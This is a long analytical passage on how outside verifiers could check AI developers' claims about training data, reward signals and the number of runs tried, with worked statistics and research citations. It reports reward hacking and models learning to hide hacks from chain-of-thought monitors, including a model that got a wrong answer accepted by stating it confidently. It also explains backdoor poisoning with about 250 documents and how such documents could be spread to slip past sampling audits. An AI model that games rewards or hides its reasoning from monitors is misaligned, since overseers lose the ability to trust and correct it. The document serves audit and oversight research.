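Even with perfect comparison texts, one document leaves a weak trace. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) applied one of the strongest known tests, which involves training many comparison models, to models of up to a billion weights. In practical settings the AUC stayed below 0.7. Shi and colleagues tried 18 methods that don't need comparison models, on carefully matched texts. The best reached 0.68, including one of the simplest, which compares the model's loss with how well an ordinary compression program shrinks the text. Larger models were easier to test up to 13 billion weights, but results levelled off at 32 billion.

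Banaei and colleagues avoided guesswork by running a randomized experiment on OLMo 2, a family of language models whose maker, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data and its order. They re-ran the last 50 billion tokens of pre-training for the version with a billion weights and inserted new documents, choosing one at random from each of 7,814 pairs matched on source, length and difficulty. The institute's own run, which used otherwise identical data, showed what the model would have been like without the insertions, a comparison that no real auditor would have.

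Inserting a document new to the model into the training data once raised the probability of each of its tokens by about 2% on average. This effect is real but small compared with the variation between documents. The simplest comparison of the two runs, set to flag 1% of unused documents, caught only 3.8% of the inserted ones. Adjusting for how predictable each token was and setting a separate threshold for each source raised this to 31.4%. Training also affected documents that were never inserted, as the Harry Potter example predicts. Scientific papers outside the inserted set became about 4% more probable per token because the model had trained on other papers, which is nearly twice the effect of inserting a paper itself.

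A test that detects only 3.8% of training documents is a poor basis for accusations. If half of the suspected documents were in the training data, 79% of those the test flags will be true members, but that share falls below 4% if only one in a hundred was.

Training on a collection of documents is easier to detect than training on a single document, because random variation averages out over many documents while the effect of training doesn't. Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that training had used the collection, at a 5% false-positive rate. They needed 14 pairs with a more realistic comparison model, trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with only the published checkpoint from before the insertions.

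In *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (November 2026), Niu, Ge and Huang turned this difference into a procedure. The auditor cuts each document into chunks, scores each chunk with several membership tests, and combines the scores so that a few revealing passages can strongly affect the result. The auditor then ranks each document against documents known to be unused, as in the example with 999 articles. The auditor can use the results to judge the whole collection or to list suspect documents, with a limit on the expected share of false accusations in the list.

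| What the developer trained on | Share of single documents caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|
| Documents inserted once into pre-training (Banaei and colleagues, simplest comparison) | 3.8% |
| The same, with both adjustments | 31.4% |
| Scientific papers in pre-training (Niu and colleagues) | 15.6% |
| Synthetic articles, ten passes of fine-tuning (Niu and colleagues) | 15.2% |
| Medical questions and answers, two passes of fine-tuning (Niu and colleagues) | 53.5% |

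Niu and colleagues tested collections of scientific papers in which half the papers were training data. They detected about 75% of the collections when each held 30 papers, and all of them when each held 100. But when they limited false accusations to 10%, their list of suspected papers included fewer than a tenth of the papers used in training. So a publisher could have good evidence that a developer used its journals but be unable to name most of the articles.

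The guarantees depend on the known unused documents being interchangeable with the target documents that training didn't use. If the two groups differ, the error rate can rise by as much as the difference, which an outside auditor can't measure directly. In the medical data, including more long answers among the comparison records could push false accusations above the 10% limit. To fit the scoring, the auditor also has to know whether some documents were used, perhaps with the developer's help. So the procedure doesn't refute Zhang and colleagues, because their objection applies to the assumption of interchangeability, which the auditor still has to justify. That assumption is most credible where someone held documents back at random before training. Halden could do this by keeping a random tenth of its unpublished material out of what it licenses.

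### Tests that use the order of the data

A developer's own record makes a different test possible, with exact error rates. Models retain late training examples better than early ones. If the developer shuffled its data, nothing except training in that order should make a model's losses follow the order. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, therefore compute the rank correlation

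ρ = corr( log-probability of example i, position of example i in training )

where a value well above zero shows that the model descends from that run. They tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 to 12 billion weights. In all but six cases, the chance of so strong a correlation in an unrelated model was at most about 1 in 100 million.

Someone who suspects that a company built a product on another developer's model can run this test by querying the product. A verifier can also use it to confirm that a released model came from the recorded run. The test can't determine whether a particular text was in the data, because the correlation comes from thousands of examples and would hardly change if a few entries were false.

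### Excluding an exact text

A negative result from a membership test is almost no evidence that a text was left out of training. The test that catches 3.8% of training documents returns a negative for the other 96.2%, and for 99% of unused documents. A verifier who was 50% confident that the developer hadn't used a text would be 50.7% confident after a negative result. A document's effect on the model also fades as training continues. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, documents from the first 4,000 updates kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of the run.

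The verifier can search for the text if the record runs without a gap from the initial weights. How much the search can find depends on whether the verifier has only the finished model or can also read the training data, a distinction Liu and Sharma make. A verifier with the model and the certificate can check that a public benchmark didn't appear word for word in training. Liu and Sharma say the verifier also needs the training data to catch a developer that falsely claims to have withheld a text. Access to the data also allows a search for paraphrases and translations, which share no long run of tokens with the original.

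If the data must stay secret, the developer could run the search itself and prove the result in zero knowledge. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, designed ZkAudit for searches like this, such as a check for copyrighted material. They put the cost of an audit at as little as $108 for an image classifier and $10 for a simple recommender system. Both models are far smaller than a modern language model.

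### Forged records

Searching the record can't show that data was left out if the record names the wrong data. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argued in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that a developer could write such a record without changing the model. They were studying unlearning, in which a developer removes the influence of someone's data from a trained model, but their argument applies to any claim that data was excluded.

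A training step depends on the data only through the gradient, and different data can give the same gradient. For example, the one-weight model from the section on proofs has a weight of 2 and predicts 2x. Its gradient is the error times x, so two examples with different values of x have the same gradient if that product is the same.

```
real example     x = 3, y =  5    error = 6 − 5    = 1    gradient = 1 · 3 = 3
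forged example   x = 1, y = −1    error = 2 − (−1) = 3    gradient = 3 · 1 = 3
```

Both examples move the weight from 2 to 1.7. If the developer trained on the real example but recorded the forged one, replaying the training would not reveal the substitution.

In a real run, the forger looks for a batch that lacks the forbidden text but has nearly the same average gradient as the batch that contained it. Thudi and colleagues did this by drawing many batches from the rest of the dataset and keeping the closest match. They concluded that nobody can prove from the weights, or even from the path the weights took during training, that a data point was not used, and that a developer can only offer evidence that it ran a particular procedure. A developer could also use a forged record to rebut an accusation based on membership inference. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) studies this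 kind of rebuttal.

The threat from data forging depends on how much error the verifier tolerates. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured the rounding differences between honest repetitions of the same training steps, for several kinds of network on tables, images and text. The known forging methods left errors that were often several orders of magnitude larger, so a verifier who sets the tolerance no higher than ordinary rounding noise would catch them. The paper also considered perfect forgeries, which are invented batches that give exactly the right gradient. For simple networks there may be infinitely many of these, but most contain impossible values, such as pixels outside the range from 0 to 255. Suliman and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that finding a valid one may be computationally infeasible even for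 very simple models.

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculated how rare forging data are. If ε is the allowed difference between the gradients, the share of possible data points that fall within it shrinks roughly as

ε^((d − r)/2)

where d is the number of values that describe a data point and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. With d − r = 100, halving the tolerance divides the bound by 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion. A forger who draws ordinary data at random would almost never succeed. A forger can search deliberately, of course, but Dixit and colleagues expect the results to look unlike natural data, so that a statistical check of the declared batches could expose them. The mathematics treats data as continuous quantities, which fits images better than text.

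The forger in these studies works after training, when the weights at every step are known. A commitment made before training removes that advantage, because the developer can't later swap one batch for another. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also proposes selecting batches with publicly verifiable random numbers, so that the developer can't assemble one to suit the forgery. Random selection doesn't help if the dataset contains a near-copy of the forbidden text, which would produce almost the same gradient in any batch. For that case, under the same proposal, the developer proves how similar each example's gradient is to that of the forbidden text and flags examples whose gradients are too close.

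Thudi and colleagues' point still holds if the developer writes its record after training or the verifier allows a loose tolerance. But nobody has demonstrated a forgery of a language model's training when the record is committed in advance, the data order is fixed, and the tolerance is near the rounding noise. Nobody has proved such a forgery impossible either, but a developer that wanted to hide a text would probably find it easier to report a step falsely and hope the verifier doesn't catch it by replay.

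### Excluding a topic

Clause 4 excludes a subject, so the verifier can't search for a fixed list of texts. The verifier has to use a filter to identify documents about enhancing pathogens, and the check won't catch any that the filter misses.

Suppose a developer's raw collection has a billion documents, of which 100,000 are about enhancing pathogens, and its filter catches 95% of those. The developer removes everything the filter flags. Even with a perfect record of the training data and a perfect proof that no document in it triggers the filter, 5,000 documents about enhancing pathogens remain.

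The verifier can hardly find these documents by sampling. They make up about 5 in every million, so an expert would have to read some 600,000 documents at random to have a 95% chance of finding even one. Testing the filter takes far less work. The verifier collects 300 texts that experts agree are on the topic, keeps them secret from whoever built the filter, and counts how many the filter catches. If it catches all 300, the verifier can be 95% confident that it misses less than 1% of such texts, which could still let nearly 1,000 of the 100,000 through. The 1% figure holds only for texts like the ones in the test. A filter that does well on English journal articles may do badly on scanned theses or forum posts in Russian.

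The developer has a reason to prefer a looser filter. A strict filter that flags 1% of harmless documents would discard about 10 million of them to remove 95,000 dangerous ones. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, the stricter filter removed nearly twice as much data as the looser one. A verifier should therefore ask both which filter the developer used and how often it misses texts the verifier chose.

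### Entry through a teacher model

A developer can remove every document on a topic and still train on text written by a model that learned from those documents. Most developers now use some synthetic text, and the model that writes it is often called the teacher. If Larch-1's teacher trained on virology papers, its explanations or exercises might repeat some of their content. A good filter should catch much of this, since the dangerous content is explicit in the text.

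Traits can also pass through text that shows no sign of them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model, GPT-4.1 nano, to favour owls and had it write lists of numbers. They threw out any answer that contained anything but numbers in the right format, then fine-tuned the original model, without the instruction, on the rest. The model named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. In another experiment, the lists came from a model that gave harmful answers after fine-tuning on insecure code. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A model trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to ordinary questions nearly 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for models trained on numbers from unaltered models.

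The effect depends on the two models starting from the same or very similar weights, and it largely vanished when the teacher and student came from different model families. Cloud and colleagues give a mathematical reason. If the teacher is one small gradient step away from a starting point it shares with the student, then training the student to imitate the teacher's outputs on any subject moves the student's weights in the teacher's direction, or at worst not away from it. If the starting points differ, training on the same outputs moves the student's weights in an unrelated direction.

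If the record names the teacher, the verifier can check the condition by comparing the teacher's initial weights with the student's, or by using the similarity test for copied models described earlier. The condition will often hold, because developers often generate training text with an earlier version of the same model. But these experiments transferred preferences and general tendencies, so they are weak evidence that a laboratory protocol could be transmitted through lists of numbers. For clause 4, the text that a teacher writes openly about biology is the greater worry.

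### When a few documents matter

A miss rate that leaves a few hundred documents undetected can matter, because that many can affect even a large model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and added documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 such documents were enough at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Gibberish is a fairly simple behaviour to plant, and a subtler one might need more documents.

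Suppose a developer or an employee trains on 250 such documents and leaves them out of the record, and the verifier checks a random 1% of the training steps. The chance of finding at least one of the documents depends on how they are spread across the training steps.

| Arrangement of the 250 documents | Chance that the check finds at least one |
|---|---|
| Undeclared, each in a different step | 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰ = 92% |
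| Undeclared, ten in each of 25 steps | 1 − 0.99²⁵ = 22% |
| Undeclared, all in one step | 1% |
| Declared, but disguised as ordinary text | 0% |

The top row assumes that replay always detects a single undeclared document among the hundreds in a batch. If it detects the document only half the time, the 92% falls to 71%. Liu and Sharma's high detection rates also apply to evenly spread data, which is easiest to catch. It is unclear whether 250 documents would still plant a backdoor if they all appeared in one training step, especially an early one, since later training might erase the backdoor. A developer planning to cheat could test this on small models first.

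The documents in the last row are in the committed dataset, and the developer trained on them exactly as the record states, so every replay and proof will pass. The filter for pathogen texts will pass them too, since they aren't about pathogens. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues list this kind of poisoning as an attack ZkAudit doesn't protect against. To find such documents, the verifier would need to suspect what they do and search the data for that.

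### Grading clauses 3 and 4

Clause 3 is in the second grade, meaning it can be checked against a record committed in advance, if Halden supplies a signed hash of its archive and a copy of the licence. It moves up to the first grade if the model can reproduce long passages of the archive, or if Halden planted random numbers in the archive. Both kinds of evidence can show that the developer trained on Halden's text, but only the record can show how much of it was used.

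A developer might make the stronger claim that it used only licensed data. This excludes everything outside a list, yet it is easier to check than clause 4 because it needs no classifier. The verifier only has to confirm that each document in the run appears on a licensor's signed list. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposed a national data trust that would license training text to commercial developers and verify that they used no other text. If such a trust published the Merkle root of its collection, every training document would need a Merkle path to that root.

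Clause 4 also reaches the second grade if it is reworded as "no document in the declared run triggers filter F". The verifier can then check it by sampling, although sampling is poor at detecting a handful of documents in one step. To verify the plain wording, that the data contained no texts on enhancing pathogens, experts would have to agree on which texts count and then read all the data. In practice, the verifier can only estimate how many such texts remain from the filter's miss rate and the number of documents it removed.

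If the developer means that Larch-1 learned nothing from such texts even indirectly, Larch-1's own training record isn't enough to verify the claim. The verifier would also need the records of every model that wrote text for the run, of those models' teachers, and so on. For a model trained on recent web pages, nobody could assemble all these records, because many of the pages contain text from unidentifiable models.

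## Claims about objectives and reward signals

Clause 5 of the invented model card says that no reward depended on Larch-1's written reasoning. This is a claim about the training objective. Developers use "objective" to mean the loss or reward code that ran, the behaviour they wanted that code to produce, or the goal the model acquired.

Suppose the developer wants Larch-1 to write correct software, and the reward code returns the share of hidden tests that a program passes. With this reward code, the model might learn to write correct programs, or to recognise the tests and return the expected answers. Only the code that ran is a fact about the training record. The developer can commit to a design document to prove that it wrote down its intention before the run, but the document doesn't show that training achieved it. The goal the model acquired is a property of the finished weights, and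 a later section covers it.

Developers can be wrong about what their reward code encourages. In an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it had searched its training tasks for mismatches between the instructions and the reward. It fixed many but missed some. Anthropic also tested its training monitor on known reward hacks, which are ways to score well without doing the task as intended. The monitor reliably caught about 90% of them. In one hack it missed, the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. A training record of that episode could be completely accurate, because the declared grader did give the answer a high score.

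### Checking which reward ran

An episode is one attempt at a task, including the model's reasoning, its use of tools and its answer. Before training on episodes, the developer commits to everything that turns one into a score:

- the reward code, with its software libraries and test files;
- the weights of any reward model, which is a model trained to predict which answers people prefer;
- the prompt, weights and settings of any judge, which is a general language model instructed to grade answers;
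- the formula that combines the separate scores.

During training, the developer logs the exact input and output of every scorer, and commits to each batch of episodes before updating the weights on it. The verifier then picks episodes at random and recomputes their scores. Suppose the declared formula is

reward = 0.7 × (share of tests passed) + 0.3 × (judge's score) − 0.1 × (tokens / 10,000)

An episode that passed 8 of 10 tests, got 0.5 from the judge and used 5,000 tokens should have a reward of 0.56 + 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.66. If the log contains 0.76, the developer has left something out of its formula. The chance of finding a false reward follows the same sampling formula as for replayed steps. A judge that samples its text at random may score the same episode differently each time, so the developer should also log the judge's seed.

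Correct scores in the log don't prove that training used them, since a developer could log one set and train on another. So the verifier also has to replay some of the updates, computing the next weights from the logged episodes and rewards. Many current methods score a group of answers to the same question and use only each answer's difference from the group average, so the log has to include the whole group.

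Reward code also changes during a model's development. After early internal use of Mythos Preview, Anthropic added training tasks that penalised behaviour such as unauthorised access and destructive workarounds. Each change needs its own dated commitment. Otherwise, the developer could show the verifier the final reward code and imply that it had been in use from the start.

### Proving a reward model's score

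To recompute a reward model's score, the verifier needs the model. The developer may want to keep it secret, or may be renting it from another company. Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *VRMaaS*, built a system that proves that a score came from a committed reward model without publishing the model. (The name stands for "verifiable reward-model-as-a-service".)

An ordinary proof that a model computed a score does not rule out fraud, because a provider can attach the proof to another request or claim that it came from another model. Liao and colleagues therefore designed VRMaaS, which ties each proof to the request, the committed weights, the numerical settings and the checking program. In tests on two small models, the ordinary proof still passed after six kinds of substitution, including a stale result and a swapped model commitment, while a reduced version of VRMaaS rejected all six.

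They also ran the full system on existing reward models with 1 to 8 billion weights, using one A100 GPU.

| Weights in the reward model | Length of the text | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 256 tokens | 49.8 s |
| 1 billion | 1,024 tokens | 94.3 s |
| 3 billion | 512 tokens | 122.9 s |
| 8 billion | 512 tokens | 206.1 s |

Checking a proof took between 1.94 and 5.11 seconds. Three quarters of the 206 seconds in the bottom row went into showing that the numbers in the computation matched the committed weights.

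At that speed, proving every score in a run of a million episodes would take about 57,000 GPU-hours. Proving a random 1% would take about 570, a small amount of compute for a large developer. But Liao and colleagues tested texts of at most 1,024 tokens, and a current model may write tens of thousands of tokens in one episode.

The proof covers a version of the reward model that uses whole numbers. In 200 comparisons at each setting, this version gave the higher score to the same answer as the original model 93.5% to 99% of the time, with the lowest agreement on the longest texts. A developer that trained on the original model's scores would therefore have proofs of slightly different scores, so it should also train on the whole-number version's scores.

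The main limitation for clause 5 is that Liao and colleagues' proof doesn't cover the conversion of text into numbers. A verifier learns that the committed model produced the score from some set of input numbers, but not that those numbers represent the declared text. The proof therefore can't rule out that the input included the model's reasoning. It also can't show that the reward model is any good, as they acknowledge.

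### Replay when the model writes its own training data

In reinforcement learning, the model writes the episodes during the run, drawing each token at random from the probabilities it has just computed. A tiny rounding difference can change which token it draws, and every later token may then differ. If this happened on average once in 10,000 tokens, a 10,000-token episode would be identical on a second run only about 37% of the time.

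The verifier can get around this by feeding the logged text through the declared checkpoint, computing the probability of each token, and checking that the logged random numbers would have selected those tokens. A few mismatches are acceptable where a random number fell almost exactly on the boundary between two tokens. This check also takes less time than regenerating the episode, because the model can process all the tokens of a known text in parallel.

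Large runs are usually asynchronous, meaning that some machines generate episodes while others update the weights. An episode may begin under one version of the weights and end under a later one, so the log has to record which version generated each token. The contents of a batch may also depend on which episodes finished first, and no seed determines that. A dishonest developer could therefore drop episodes it doesn't like and claim they arrived too late. To prevent this, the developer can log every episode when it starts, and the verifier can ask what happened to the ones that never reached a batch.

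Tool outputs can change between training and verification. If the model searched the web in March, a verifier who repeats the search in June may get different results. The developer can log the search results so that the verifier can replay the rest of the episode from there, but the verifier has to trust the log unless the website or a secure chip signed the results. Tools that run in a sealed environment, such as a program that executes the model's code, are easier to reproduce because the developer can save a copy of the whole environment. A judge model hosted by another company may become unavailable when that company retires it.

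If the log contains all of this, a verifier can replay reinforcement learning step by step, though the log is much larger than for pre-training and the verifier has to trust parts of it. Zero-knowledge proofs for such runs are further off. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect that their design will need an extension to cover reinforcement learning, but not a complete redesign.

### Whether the reasoning affected the score

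Read literally, clause 5 is almost certainly false. A model's reasoning influences its answer, and the score depends on the answer. The developer presumably means that no scorer responded to the reasoning directly. Write S(q, c, a) for the score when the question is q, the reasoning is c and the answer is a. The claim is then

S(q, c, a) = S(q, c′, a)

for any other reasoning c′. This is a claim about information flow, because it says that information from the reasoning can reach the score only through the answer.

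The claim matters because developers read the reasoning to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI reported in 2025 that reasoning models often write openly about planning to cheat on a task, and that another model can flag these passages. It also found that strong direct supervision of the reasoning can teach models to hide their intent while still misbehaving.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a test that follows from the equation. (CoT stands for "chain of thought", another name for the written reasoning.) The verifier picks random episodes, changes only the reasoning in each, and runs the scorer again. If the score changes, the scorer used the reasoning.

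If the judge is noisy, the verifier has to separate the effect from ordinary variation in the scores. Suppose the judge's scores for the same input have a standard deviation of 0.05, and access to the reasoning shifts them by 0.01 on average. A single episode would not reveal the shift, but scoring about 400 episodes with and without that access would give an 80% chance of detecting it.

The choice of replacement text also matters, and a verifier should try the kinds of content that a grader would be most likely to punish. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, which covers a similar case at OpenAI, describes a hypothetical grader that lowers the score only when the reasoning mentions a power-seeking goal, which happens in 0.1% of episodes. A verifier who blanks out the reasoning in 100 random episodes has about a 10% chance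 of including one of these, while inserting such a passage into ordinary reasoning should lower the score at once.

Reading the scorers' logged inputs is simpler still. Redwood Research suggests auditing 100 of them at random. If 8% of the inputs contain reasoning, the chance that the audit finds none is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. If only 0.01% do, the audit has a 1% chance of finding one.

The strongest evidence comes from the system's design. If every episode must pass through one short program that removes the reasoning before any scorer receives the episode, the verifier can inspect that program and then check that no scorer gets its input any other way. This covers rare cases that sampling would miss. The developer could then reword clause 5 as "no scoring program received the model's reasoning as input", which a verifier can check without measuring small shifts in noisy scores.

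### Cases in which scorers read the reasoning

Anthropic says it doesn't train against monitoring of its models' reasoning, with two exceptions. One was a technical error that let reward code read the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and some science and mathematics. The error also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons.

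Redwood Research lists two earlier incidents at Anthropic. One was a separate error that exposed less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. The other, with Opus 4, seems to have happened because the company hadn't made clear whether it wanted to avoid training on the reasoning at all. Redwood Research guesses that noticing the larger error would have taken a few hours of someone's time, and that building a process to catch such errors beforehand would have taken a couple of weeks.

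OpenAI found its own case by scanning past training runs with an automated detector it had built. According to Redwood Research, some graders had received the model's reasoning, and these graders scored 1.5% of the episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI compared graders with and without access to the reasoning and found no easily measurable effect on the scores. A standard measure of how well a monitor can use the model's reasoning also stayed fairly constant during the affected training.

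Redwood Research considered this moderately strong evidence that the error did little harm, but noted that the comparison couldn't rule out access having changed 1% of the scores. If the whole run involved ten trillion tokens, which is Redwood's rough guess, 1% of 1.5% of that would still be 1.5 billion tokens of training in which the reasoning affected the score. Nobody knows how much such pressure it takes to stop a model from mentioning something it rarely mentions anyway.

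A small training run at Google, separate from any production model, shows what can happen when scoring puts direct pressure on a model's reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an analysis of the run from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but solutions with the marks of a hack became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the scorer could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the decline in mentions.

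If these figures all refer to the same hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start of the run there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46. Someone who monitored the run by counting suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

Anthropic or OpenAI could have sincerely published clause 5 before discovering its own error, and the claim would have been false. Anthropic's larger error affected three models. A verifier therefore needs the log even when the developer is honest. OpenAI's scan shows that a developer can correct its own claim long afterwards if it kept enough of the record to search.

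### Routes that the test misses

Training can affect a model's reasoning even if no scorer ever received it. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so a habit learned in one can spread to the other. Suppose a judge marks down answers that say "I'm not sure this is right". The model may stop writing the phrase in its answers and then in its reasoning too, even though changing the reasoning while keeping the answer the same would not change the score.

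Redwood Research notes that researchers have observed this kind of spillover. It also reports that Anthropic's models sometimes do their thinking in the answer, where scorers can legitimately read it, and guesses that this has shaped the models' reasoning more than the accidents did.

OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes new models on the outputs of old ones, and Redwood Research warns that a new model could also inherit reasoning habits that came from a mistake in an old model's training. Larch-1's own reward log would not show such a mistake, so the verifier would need the reward logs of every model that supplied reasoning for the run.

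A length penalty can also lead a developer to make a false claim unknowingly. The example formula above subtracts 0.1 for every 10,000 tokens, and most of those tokens may be reasoning. The score then depends directly on how long the model reasons, so clause 5 is false even if no grader read the reasoning. A verifier who replaced each piece of reasoning with another of equal length would miss this.

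### Different rewards with the same best policy

A verifier who has only the finished model cannot, in general, work out what its developer rewarded, because different rewards can favour exactly the same behaviour. The simplest case occurs in training methods that compare each answer's score with its group's average. If one reward function gives four answers the scores 1, 0, 0 and 1, and another gives them 11, 10, 10 and 11, the differences from the average are identical and so are the updates.

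Potential-based shaping is a less obvious case. The developer assigns a number Φ, called a potential, to each situation the model can be in, with zero at the start and at the end. It then replaces the reward r for each move with

r′ = r + Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

Suppose a model has to repair a program and gets 10 points for a working repair. The developer assigns a potential of 4 to the situation where the model has found the bug, and 0 to every other situation.

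| What the model does | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the bug, then repairs it | 0 + 10 = 10 | 4 + 6 = 10 |
| Finds the bug, then gives up | 0 + 0 = 0 | 4 − 4 = 0 |
| Guesses at a repair and fails | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The model gains 4 points when it finds the bug and loses them again on its next move. Along any path the added terms cancel, so every path keeps its original total and the best policy stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this for potentials in general in 1999. (If later rewards count for less, by a factor γ per move, the formula uses γΦ(next situation).)

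One developer could truthfully say "we rewarded the model for finding bugs" and another could truthfully deny it, even though the ideal model would behave identically under both rewards. Real training doesn't produce the ideal model, and developers use shaping because it can speed up learning, so the two trained models might differ somewhat. But nobody could reliably tell from that difference which reward code ran.

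Small changes to the code can also matter a lot. If the developer forgets to take the 4 points back, the model can earn more by restoring the bug and finding it again, as often as the task allows. A verifier has to read the whole formula, because a description such as "we gave a bonus for finding bugs" fits both versions.

### Filtering as a hidden reward

A developer can also push a model towards a behaviour with no reward at all. Suppose the model writes many answers, the developer keeps some and throws the rest away, and then it fine-tunes the model on the ones it kept. The loss is the ordinary one for predicting the next token. Let k(y) be 1 if the developer kept answer y and 0 if not, and let π(y) be the probability that the model writes y. Fine-tuning moves the weights in the direction

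average over kept answers of ∇ log π(y) = (1 / share kept) × average over all answers of k(y) ∇ log π(y)

In its basic form, reinforcement learning with a reward r moves them in the direction

average over all answers of r(y) ∇ log π(y)

Training a model only on answers that pass a filter has the same effect as giving the kept answers a reward of 1 and the discarded answers a reward of 0. The match is exact only for the first step, because by the second step the model has changed and the answers come from its earlier version. If the developer has the model write new answers and filters them again, training continues to push the model toward answers that pass the filter.

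For example, suppose 300 of 1,000 answers include reasoning that expresses doubt, and a filter meant to remove rambling text discards half of those 300 and none of the others. Of the 850 answers left, 150, or 17.6%, express doubt. If the model learns to express doubt at the same rate as the answers it is trained on, and the developer repeats the process, the share falls to 9.7% after the second round and 5.1% after the third. No one wrote a reward for confidence, and the person who built the filter may not have been thinking about confidence.

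The second exception in Anthropic's disclosure is that some of its fine-tuning data came from transcripts of earlier models, which the company had screened using filters with access to the reasoning. A claim such as "we never optimised for X" can therefore be true of every recorded loss and reward but false of the whole process. The same can happen when a developer chooses which checkpoint to release by its score on a test.

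A filtered dataset doesn't show what the filter removed. To check a filter, the verifier needs its code and a commitment to the full dataset from before filtering. It can then rerun the filter on a sample and compare how often a feature X appears before and after. If X appears in 30% of the examples before filtering and 17.6% after, the filter has selected against X, even if the developer didn't intend it to.

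The grade of clause 5 therefore depends on its wording. "No scoring program in the declared run received the reasoning" belongs in the second grade, because a record that the developer committed during the run is enough. "Nothing we did selected for how the reasoning looked" belongs in the third grade at best, because the developer could have generated and filtered examples on any computer before the declared run began. The verifier would also need the records of any earlier models whose outputs were used in the run.

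### Human raters

Some rewards come from human judgments. Usually, a rater reads two answers and picks the better one, and the developer trains a reward model on many thousands of these choices. This training is an ordinary run on a fixed dataset, so a verifier can replay it like any other.

The developer can also record each choice, along with the two answers, the time the rater took and the version of the written guidelines. If raters sign their choices with keys that the developer doesn't hold, the developer can't alter the choices afterwards. The firm that employs the raters can confirm that they are real people, which guards against a developer passing off a model's ratings as human.

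None of this shows that a rater read the answers. Timing gives some indication, since nobody can compare two answers of a thousand words each in four seconds, but a rater who pastes both into a chatbot and waits a minute will appear to have read them. Raters are also influenced by more than the guidelines. A supervisor may tell them on a call to prefer confident answers, or the firm may stop giving work to those who often disagree with the majority.

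A verifier can look for such influences by having independent raters repeat a sample of the comparisons under the written guidelines. Suppose the original raters picked the more confident answer 55% of the time and unbiased raters would pick it 50% of the time. The verifier would need about 1,600 comparisons from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The verifier also has to guess that confidence is what to measure. Even then, a difference doesn't prove that anyone gave a secret instruction, because two groups may read the same guidelines differently.

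Interviews with former raters may reveal more than the log about what their supervisors told them. The verifier should also ask for the ratings that the developer collected but didn't use. The developer can also filter ratings by dropping raters whose preferences it dislikes, and the reward model will then learn the preferences of those who remain.

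## Claims about how many runs, seeds and checkpoints were tried

In clause 6 of the invented model card, the developer claims that Larch-1 came from its only full training run. Suppose the developer had trained 20 models and released the one that did best on a safety test. Every step, document and reward in the released model's record could be as declared, but the test result would still be weaker evidence than the same result from a single attempt.

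### The arithmetic of many tries

Suppose an unsafe model passes a safety test by luck 5% of the time, and a developer's method produces only unsafe models. If the developer trains 20 of them, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Suppose a verifier thinks it equally likely that the method produces only safe models, which always pass, or only unsafe ones. If one model passes in one attempt, the verifier can be 95% confident that it is safe. If the developer was willing to make up to 20 attempts and report only a pass, that confidence falls to 61%. If the verifier learns that 19 models failed first, it falls to zero, because a method that produces only safe models would have had no failures.

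Many tests produce a score instead of a pass. If the scores of equally good models vary according to a normal distribution, the best of them will on average lie this far above the mean:

| Models tried | Expected lead of the best, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

In practice the models also differ from one another, so part of the winner's lead is real. If both kinds of variation are normal, the real part is

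variance between models / (variance between models + variance of the test)

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that the variance between training seeds was about twice the variance from the test's limited sample of questions. At that ratio, two thirds of the winner's lead would remain in a retest on new questions of the same kind. On a safety test, even that remaining lead may not mean the model is safer, because a model can also score better by learning to recognise that kind of test.

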